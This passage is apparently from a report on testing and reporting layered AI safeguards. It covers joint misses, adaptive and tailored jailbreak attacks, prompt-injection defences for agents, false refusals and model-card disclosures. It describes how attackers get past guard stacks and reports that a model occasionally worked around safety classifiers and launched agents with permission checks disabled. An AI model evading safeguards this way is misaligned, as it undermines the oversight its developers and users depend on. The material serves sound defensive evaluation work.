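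Each layer's own miss rate also changes under attack. In an illustrative calculation, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a model, an input classifier and an output filter fixed chances of 60%, 70% and 50% of stopping a direct attack, so 6% of attacks get past all three. But an attacker can look for requests that the classifier reliably misses, and then the 70% no longer applies. *STACK* (2025) reports that an attack designed for layered defences succeeded against a pipeline of openly available safeguard models on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests.

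### Shared aims, joint misses and whole-stack failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that testers often confuse:

- Shared aims are the harmful goals that testers can achieve against each of two layers when they attack the layers separately, with requests tailored to each one.
- Joint misses are the requests that both layers miss when testers give them identical inputs. The joint-miss formula applies to these.
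- Whole-stack failures are the harmful goals that testers achieve when they attack all the layers together.

An invented example shows why none of these can replace another. Testers try to achieve ten prohibited aims, such as deleting the logs or copying a customer list. They achieve six against each of two layers on its own, which gives them 12 successful requests. They then give all 12 requests to both layers, and finally they attack the two layers together. Three different pairs of layers could give these results:

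| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims achieved against both layers separately | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Successful requests that both layers miss | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Aims achieved against the assembled pair | 4 | 0 | 6 |

In pairs A and B, each request gets past only the layer the testers wrote it for. For four of the aims, the testers can find new requests that get past both layers of pair A at once, but they can't do this for pair B. Testing the layers separately doesn't reveal this difference.

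The two layers in pair C miss exactly the same requests, so having both is no better than having one. But the attack depends partly on luck, and it achieved different aims against each layer, with only two in common. A fresh attack on the assembled pair achieves six aims, rather than the two that this overlap would suggest.

Joint misses are still the right basis for estimating the risk from employees who don't probe the system. To estimate the risk from an adaptive adversary, testers have to attack the assembled system.

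### Seven safeguards and an unprotected control

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They used 100 harmful aims and an automated attack that adapted to whichever safeguard it faced, and repeated every attack three times. Where a safeguard had an adjustable threshold, they set it to block about 1% of a set of ordinary instructions.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded against each safeguard alone. Its last two columns come from a separate test in which every safeguard, and the unprotected model, received the same 800 attack requests:

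| Safeguard | Attack success | Blocked, of 800 shared requests | φ with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – | – |
| Reminder prompt, which encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 0 | 0.65 |
| Early probe, which reads the model's activity near the start of its processing | 75% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Anomaly check, which looks for unusual surface patterns | 74% | 7 | 0.98 |
| Middle probe, which reads the model's activity about halfway through | 73% | 30 | 0.94 |
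| Likelihood filter, which blocks improbable text | 72% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Perturbation vote, which runs the model on altered copies of the request | 65% | 0 | 0.44 |
| Guard model, which classifies requests and answers | 3% | 786 | 0.07 |

Only the guard made a large difference. Two safeguards did slightly worse than no protection, but this isn't evidence that they helped the attacker, because the attacker got more attempts against the safeguards than against the unprotected model.

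Testers have to compare the similarity between two safeguards with a control. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's control, repeated attacks on the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishably above that. The most similar pair exceeded the average by only 0.026, while the three control values differed from each other by up to 0.094. The safeguards are still far from independent, because some attack goals are easier to achieve than others whichever safeguard is in place.

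The test on shared requests can identify layers that change almost nothing, because their φ with the unprotected model is close to 1. Four of the seven safeguards had a φ of at least 0.94. The reminder prompt had a φ of only 0.65, but the attack requests still succeeded 71% of the time with it, compared with 74% without it. Testers need to compare success rates as well as φ, because a safeguard can change which requests succeed without much changing how many do.

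Counting blocked requests can be just as misleading. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama-2-7B, a model that refuses more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack requests. Its φ with the unprotected model was still 0.97, because nearly all the requests it blocked would have failed anyway.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a similar problem in how researchers credit guards. They counted a guard's refusals separately from those of the model behind it. When the guard read attacks in the form an attacker would send, it blocked 28 to 30% of requests and the model refused another 34 to 44%, so the guard was responsible for less than half of the refusals. When the harmful content arrived in a form the guard doesn't read, the model produced every refusal.

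When the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind each disguised attack, it blocked 98 in 100, and attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. A guard in real use would never see the plain request. Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to the design of testing software, which may store the original request and the attacker's version without marking which one a defence should read.

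### Results for the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked several combinations of safeguards as working systems. They compared the results with a prediction from the separate attacks, namely the share of aims that had succeeded against every layer in the combination:

| Stack | Attack success, assembled | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
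| Six layers, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and reminder prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and perturbation vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The six-layer stack did about 7 points better than its best layer, but the predicted gain was about 17 points. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives 14%, which is a much worse prediction. None of the four pairs outperformed the better of its two layers. The attack on all seven layers succeeded too rarely to test the prediction.

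Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. For the pairs, luck could explain most of it, as in pair C of the invented example. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of aims, and with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict 67% for a pair of layers that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. That 7-point error is about as large as the gaps for the pairs, which range from 7 to 9 points. The error would grow with six layers, because an aim would count only if it succeeded in six separate attacks. Whatever the cause of the gap, a company that combined separate test results in this way would overestimate its protection.

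### The guard under a second attack

A tester who stopped after the first attack would probably keep the guard and discard everything else. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second automated attack that worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. It succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model, compared with 74% for the first attack. The guard reduced the second attack's success rate only slightly, to 19%, although it had reduced the first attack's to 3%.

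By their counts, an attacker who tried both methods would have succeeded with at least one in 76% of cases against the unprotected model and in 21% against the guard. The guard would still have prevented almost three quarters of the successes, but the attacker would have got through about seven times as often as in the first test.

Other safeguards' results varied even more with the attack. The likelihood filter blocked every request from a simpler, fixed attack and none from the main attack. A miss rate or a φ measured under attack therefore applies only to that attack and to the model behind the safeguard. The full stack's 2% was measured under the main attack, so it may be no more reliable than the guard's 3%.

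### The cost in false refusals

The full stack's low attack success came at a high price. Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave it 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and 400 more from a benchmark designed to reveal false refusals:

| | Attack success | False refusals, 100 counterparts | False refusals, 400 benchmark requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 74% | 8% | 16% |
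| Guard alone | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

Adding the other six layers to the guard prevented two more successful attacks out of 300 and raised false refusals on the counterparts from 26% to 83%. Both sets of harmless requests are harder than ordinary traffic, so a company's everyday false refusal rate would probably be lower. But a system that refuses 398 of 400 harmless requests in any realistic category is of little use for that category.

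Separate tests also failed to predict how many harmless requests the assembled system would refuse. When each layer ran alone, 60 of the 100 harmless counterparts drew a refusal from at least one layer. If the layers' false refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81, so the layers seemed to be wrongly refusing many of the same requests and letting more of the others through. That benefit disappeared when the layers were assembled, because the stack refused all 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused on its own, for a total of 83.

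These extra refusals are much better evidence of interaction than the attack results, because they don't depend on an attacker's luck and the count was the same in all three repetitions. The reminder prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model answers, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone.

Llama-2 gives an extreme example of the same trade-off. With all seven layers in place, none of 300 attacks succeeded, but the system also refused all 500 harmless requests.

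### How far these results apply

Both target models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are unlikely to hold for current systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main target because it is poorly protected. The method is least informative about the strongest defences, because a safeguard that almost never fails gives testers too few failures to calculate a useful correlation. This happened with the guard.

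The grading was also noisy. One researcher relabelled 618 answers, mostly ones that were difficult to grade automatically, and judged 494 harmful, compared with the automated grader's 402. Using the human labels raised measured attack success by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could affect comparisons between the weaker safeguards. With the human labels, no pair of safeguards that excluded the guard had a higher correlation than the control.

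The study used single chat requests and put the layers in only one order. A different order would make a different system, because some layers change what the next one receives.

### Stacked defences around a working agent

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 defences in 66 ways and tested the stacks on a tool-using agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stacks were meant to protect the agent from prompt injections, which are instructions that outsiders plant in material the agent reads. The user is honest in these tests, so the results don't directly measure refusals of a user's own harmful requests.

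They began with a fixed set of attacks, then tested three of the stacks with attacks tailored to the whole stack, including the order of its defences. The last column shows how often the same tailored attacks worked with no defences:

| Stack | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | The same attacks, no defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% | – | – |
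| Text markers and a tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| An action checker and a text cleaner | 50% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| Text markers, an action checker and two text cleaners | 5% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

All three stacks looked almost perfect against the fixed attacks, but tailored attacks got past each of them in roughly one case in ten. The four-layer stack completed almost no harmless work, yet tailored attacks succeeded against it as often as against the stack with text markers and a tool filter. Compared with having no defences, the four-layer stack reduced the success of the attacks tailored to it by less than half, while the stack with an action checker and text cleaner reduced the success of those tailored to it by three quarters. These comparisons are only approximate because each stack faced different attacks.

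The four-layer stack failed to complete 38 of 40 harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of these failures to interactions between defences and six to a single defence.

In one task used to study a smaller stack of defences, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The first defence added marker characters to the title, which made it long enough for the next defence to inspect. That defence removed the word "Help" because it looked like an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". Running the two defences in the opposite order solved the problem.

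The researchers repaired some of the damage by preserving information about where each piece of cleaned text had come from. The four-layer stack then completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 5%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. The researchers didn't report tailored attacks on the repaired stack, so its resistance to them may have changed.

### Tests of deployed systems

Researchers outside the developers can rarely attack the layers of a commercial system one at a time, but they can attack the whole. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the main models of four companies with their safeguards in place. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that got a system to comply with at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They tried 1,000 randomly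 assembled methods and 500 that an expert had chosen:

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random methods | Among 500 expert methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Timm and colleagues think the two strongest systems owe their results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. These results are the best sign so far that stacks can work well on current models, although the test can't separate the layers' effect from that of the models' own training. The test also excluded attacks that adjust to a system's responses, so the zeros don't show what an adaptive adversary could achieve.

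Government testers do adapt their attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test complete systems, focusing on biological risks, and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a later test in which the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

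Time is a useful measure because an adaptive adversary's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. A test with no successful attacks shows only that the testers found none with the effort they spent. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because it assumes that the cases are a random sample, and an attacker bases each attempt on what they learned from the last one.

Developers' own tests have the same limit. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to the model that FAR.AI tested, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also gave the model's cybersecurity safeguards a wider safety margin and acknowledged that they would continue to block some harmless uses.

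Fixed software checks may hold up better than a model's own defences against an attacker who adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Of the nine defence setups it faced, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

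Software can probably recognise leaked secrets more easily than most kinds of harm. The invented company's log server also has an easy task, because it can refuse every deletion without judging what the employee meant. Testers should still attack it as part of the whole system, since an adaptive adversary who can't get the server to delete logs may look for an administrator's password instead.

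## Reporting the results of a layered system

A manager approving the company's agents, or an auditor checking them for a customer, needs more than the joint miss count of 14 in 1,000. They didn't see the test, so they can't tell what counted as a failure, where the requests came from, or whether anyone tried to defeat the system. The company can report all of this on one page.

### What to report, and why

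The report should first define what counts as a failure, because the same test can give different totals under different definitions. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's review found that one was finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into smaller requests, which were also permitted. None of the 11 counts if a failure means answering a forbidden request, but some of the ten might if it means giving useful help towards a forbidden goal. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, however.

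Readers also need to know whether testers sent the same requests to every layer, attacked each layer separately, or attacked the assembled system. Even specialists confuse these tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their study described defences as failing on the same inputs when each had faced different ones.

The source of the test cases determines how far the result applies. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), many of the refusal results come from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A company that tests only easy requests will understate the error rate in ordinary use. The report should also give the number of separate scenarios, because the confidence interval is much wider for 1,000 rewordings of 100 scenarios than for 1,000 unrelated requests.

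A report should give each layer's own miss rate, so that readers can compare the layer with other tests and notice if it later gets worse. It should also give the layer's miss rate on what the earlier layers let through, because those are the inputs the layer will have to catch in use. Karne's results show how a standard score can hide the difference between the two. When requests were worded indirectly, one probe gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one about 92% of the time, but at the threshold Karne used, it flagged only 22% of the indirect requests that the model answered.

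A report should give the joint miss rate, its main result, as a count with an interval so that readers can see how few failures it is based on. It should put the rate predicted by assuming independence next to it, because readers who see the separate miss rates will probably multiply them, and the comparison shows how far off they would be.

A reader can't interpret these rates without knowing how the layers combine. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 have two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a classifier, and the system uses both verdicts to determine whether to block the request. A harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier, so the pair misses at least as many as the probe does alone. Suppose the probe missed 5% of harmful requests and the classifier missed 5% of those it received. The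 pair would miss almost 10%, while multiplying the rates would give 0.25%. The second stage is still useful because it can clear harmless requests that the probe flagged.

The report should also state whether every layer ran, because a test that feeds every case to every layer can't detect a model bypassing one. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with their permission checks disabled. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

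A manager can see from the added coverage what the company would lose by removing a layer, which the separate miss rates don't show. False refusals have to be measured on the whole stack, because the total from separate tests can be too low, as it was for Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards. Without a figure for false refusals, a system that refused every request would appear perfect. The report should also state whether an adversary adapted to the defences and how long they tried, since a miss rate on a fixed set of requests doesn't show how often someone who can keep changing their requests would get past the system.

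### The company's report

The invented company could report its results like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | All three layers let through a request that would erase firewall log entries or make them unreadable |
| Cases | 1,000 prohibited requests, written as separate scenarios to resemble what employees might ask. Each has a prepared command that testers confirmed would do the damage |
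| Method | Every layer checked every case once, whatever the others decided. Any one layer can stop an action |
| Miss rate of each layer | Worker 10%, reviewer 10%, hook 20% |
| Miss rate on what earlier layers let through | Reviewer 60% (60 of 100), hook 23% (14 of 60) |
| Joint miss rate | 1.4% (14 of 1,000), 95% interval 0.8% to 2.3% |
| Prediction if the layers were independent | 0.2% (2 of 1,000) |
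| Added coverage | Worker 8 requests, reviewer 8, hook 46 |
| False refusals of the whole stack | Not measured |
| Referrals to a person | None of the layers can refer a case |
| Adaptive adversary | None. Nobody has attacked the assembled system |
| Versions | The worker and the reviewer use the same model. A record of the model that answered each call, both sets of instructions, the hook's rules and the test dates is attached |

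The worker adds as little coverage as the reviewer does because the reviewer and the hook together would stop most of what the worker stops.

The company has no result for two entries. The missing data on false refusals matters immediately, because nobody knows how much ordinary maintenance the three layers would block. A manager could reasonably approve a small trial on this evidence, but not a system that every employee depends on.

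Someone could also summarise the same test as follows:

> Our agents work behind three independent layers of protection. In a test of 1,000 prohibited requests, the worker and the reviewer each stopped 90% and the policy hook stopped 80%, for combined protection of 99.8%. The reviewer is one of our two strongest layers.

The percentages for the separate layers are all correct. The summary misleads through what it leaves out:

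| Missing item | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Joint miss count | Two requests in 1,000 get through, when 14 did |
| Reviewer's miss rate on the worker's misses | The reviewer stops 90 of the worker's 100 misses, when it stopped 40 |
| Added coverage | The hook is the layer to cut. Removing it would let through 60 requests, while removing the reviewer would let through 22 |
| False refusals | The layers don't interfere with harmless work |
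| Adaptive adversary | The 99.8% also applies to someone who keeps trying |

The joint miss count is the worst omission, because readers can't work it out from the figures that are reported. With miss rates of 10%, 10% and 20%, anywhere from 0 to 100 requests could have gotten past all three layers. Replacing 99.8% with the true figure of 98.6% would correct the first error but leave the other four.

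### Cases that a layer refers to a person

The company's layers only approve or block. Many judges can also answer "review", and a report then has to say what became of those cases. In Yang's study, GPT-5.5 did so on 47 of the 560 prohibited actions, the three Claude judges on 2 to 17, and the fixed rules on 3. Yang lists five conclusions that changed depending on how these answers counted:

| | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
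|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Actions that GPT-5.5 added as a fourth judge | 21 | 13 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 with one Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge did significantly better than two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, which is too strong for some of them. The number of equivalent layers, for instance, only moved closer to the 1.2 to 1.3 found for two Claude judges. But all five changes went in the same direction. Counting reviews as catches favoured the judge that requested reviews most often, and made it look far more accurate than the others when it was only slightly better than Claude Opus.

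Whether reviews count as catches also affects the stack's main result. All four judges together missed 5 of the 560 actions if reviews counted and 19 if they didn't. With the fixed rules added, the stack missed 2 either way.

Yang recommends stating which verdicts count as a stop and reporting every main result both ways. A company that has human reviewers can be more precise by measuring how many of the referred cases they stop. GPT-5.5 let 8 harmful actions through outright and referred 47, so if people stop a share h of the referrals, the miss rate becomes

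(8 + 47(1 − h)) / 560

With h at 90%, the rate is 2.3%. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and with h that low the rate would be 8.7%. People reviewing referrals should do better than those testers, because they know that something looked suspicious, while the testers came across the commands during routine work. The company still has to measure h, because the referred cases may be unusually hard to judge.

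The report should also include referrals of harmless actions, because each one takes up a reviewer's time and becomes a false refusal if nobody answers and the action stays blocked. It should give the hours when reviewers are available and what the software does when a referral times out. If the software lets the action run, an unanswered referral of a harmful action is a miss.

### Recording which model answered

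A company can request one model and receive answers from another. This happened with 50 of the 112 batches that Yang meant for Claude Opus 5. In 12 of the 50, the session's record showed a refusal before the switch, and in 2 it showed a change of version but no refusal. In the other 36, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had served the call. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause.

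Developers deliberately switch models in some products. On most interfaces, requests that Fable 5.1's safeguards flag go to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes similar routing to less capable models for many cybersecurity and biology queries. Harmful requests are the most likely to trigger a switch, so a test of a layered system may measure a different model in the cases that matter most. If a company runs its worker on Fable 5.1 and its reviewer on Opus 4.8 to reduce their overlap, Opus 4.8 could still end up doing both jobs on a flagged request.

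The model name in a configuration file isn't enough to identify which model answered. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" for one judge, but DeepSeek V4 Flash answered all 1,638 calls. For GPT-5.5, Yang had only older answers with no record of the exact version, date or temperature, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

The company should also decide beforehand what to do if different model versions answer different batches. Yang had planned to base the main results on whichever version answered the most batches, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang instead reported the full set, compared the results with those from the smaller set, and disclosed the change of plan. A company in this position could also repeat the affected calls if the service lets it specify the version.

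A report should record the instructions, the settings and the way the cases reached the model, as well as the exact model version, because the version alone doesn't fully determine the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the recorded version in two rounds of Yang's tests, which used different instructions and delivered the cases differently. It raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round and on 76 in the other.

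A report of the results should name the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that run the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can use Mythos for work in those fields, so a miss rate for the shared model would not describe both products.

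### What AI developers publish

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, identifies the configuration used in each test and reports results for the model and its safeguards separately. For Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity classifiers' recall over all categories of harmful examples combined is at the top of the scale. Because this result covers only the safeguards, it doesn't show how many requests the model would have refused anyway, or how well the classifiers do on the requests it would answer.

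Anthropic's attack tests come closer to what a buyer needs because they target the safeguarded system. In one test, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls, sees when the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. It succeeds only if it achieves a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests in its 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. These results show how hard the attackers tried, but not which layer stopped them or how much protection the system would lose without that layer.

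*Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model itself responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.06% of harmless ones. The 97.84% figure hides that the model failed on more than a quarter of requests about illegal and controlled substances. A layered system's joint miss rate can hide a weak category in the same way.

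OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It ran the main refusal tests without the safeguards used in deployment, and states that its jailbreak section "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". That statement keeps readers from the common mistake of treating the results as a measure of the whole system. OpenAI adds that classifiers and other safeguards make a successful jailbreak much harder in practice, but the section has no figure for the model and the classifiers together.

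OpenAI also reports that the share of planted instructions the model resisted rose to 99.79%, from 96.23% for its predecessor. This is an average over single attempts, so it is a poor guide to how the model would fare against an attacker who makes hundreds. Another OpenAI test accounts for persistence better by plotting the model's success against the number of attempts an attacker gets. It counts a success only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of those attempts. Companies could report results for their own layered systems this way.

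In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Mowshowitz complained that Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro named many safety tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's much longer document sometimes did the same. This is one commentator's opinion of a card for an older model, so it isn't a reliable guide to what Google DeepMind publishes now.

The Anthropic and OpenAI results described here include neither a joint miss rate on identical requests nor a monitor's miss rate on the requests that the model answers, so readers can't tell from them whether the layers fail together.

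Readers can also mistake a result about one layer for a result about the whole system. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure applies only to that classifier and that technique. On 10 April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected a passage to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

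### Reasons to publish less

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. Attackers could reuse a list of requests that got past every layer. The hook's rules, a monitor's threshold, and a breakdown of which kinds of request succeed most often would also help them.

Even revealing that a safeguard exists has drawbacks. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic apologised for having made some of its safeguards invisible and said users should be able to see what safeguards are in place and why. But in the same statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it also said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

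Privacy is another reason. OpenAI bases some of its test cases on real conversations, and Anthropic samples user traffic to test its safeguards. Neither could publish those cases freely. An employer would have the same problem with requests from its own staff.

These reasons apply much more to the cases than to the counts, and Yang's study shows that the counts can be published without the cases. Yang published every layer's verdict on all 1,119 actions, listed by case number, but withheld the text of the actions because the dangerous ones were commands and code written as attacks. Anyone can use the verdicts to calculate the joint misses without learning how to cause one.

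Published counts could help an attacker choose the weaker of two systems, or show that persistence is likely to work. But an attacker can learn much of this by trying, while a customer usually can't test the system as thoroughly. The security argument for withholding a joint miss rate, an interval and a false refusal rate is therefore weak in most cases. It is stronger for narrow categories in which a single successful attack could do great harm. A developer could show the results for those categories to an auditor and publish only the combined figures.

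Developers have a commercial reason as well as a security reason to withhold joint miss rates, because these rates usually look worse than the figures they would replace. Readers can't tell which reason explains an omission. A developer can help by listing in the report what it withheld and who has seen it.

### When to repeat the test

A report describes the stack on the day of the test. Some changes require a complete new test, while others let the company reuse part of its data:

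| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every layer that uses the model, on all harmful and harmless cases |
| New instructions for an agent | That agent on all cases, then the assembled system |
| New rules in the hook | The hook on the same commands and on new ones, then the assembled system |
| New order of layers | The assembled system, and any layer that now receives different input |
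| New policy | Label all the cases again before running anything |

A new model version can change the rate of false refusals without changing the rate of misses. When Yang compared two sets of answers from DeepSeek models, the miss rate stayed near 8%, but false refusals fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. Slight differences in the instructions may explain part of the drop, since instructions alone can matter a good deal. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

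Rules take less work to retest than models. If the company changes only the hook, it can keep the worker's and the reviewer's recorded verdicts and run the new hook on the 1,000 prepared commands. The company also needs commands that the rule writers haven't seen, because if they wrote a new rule to catch some of the 14 joint misses, the hook will catch those in the next test whether or not it has improved in general.

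Each layer received a fixed input in the test that found 14 joint misses, so changing the order of the layers need not change that count. Order can affect the results of the assembled system, where one layer's output may become the next one's input.

A change of policy can turn a miss into a correct answer, so a tester who kept using labels from a stricter policy would count permitted answers as misses. For example, Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic believes is more often used for attacks.

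Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI had tested Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreaks. The change may not have weakened the protections FAR.AI tested, but only a new test could show that.

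Since a company may get no notice of such changes, it should log the model that serves each call in normal operation and rerun a random sample of its test cases on a schedule. The sample should include both cases the layers caught and cases they missed. If the company reran only the 14 joint misses, chance alone would probably make the stack look better.
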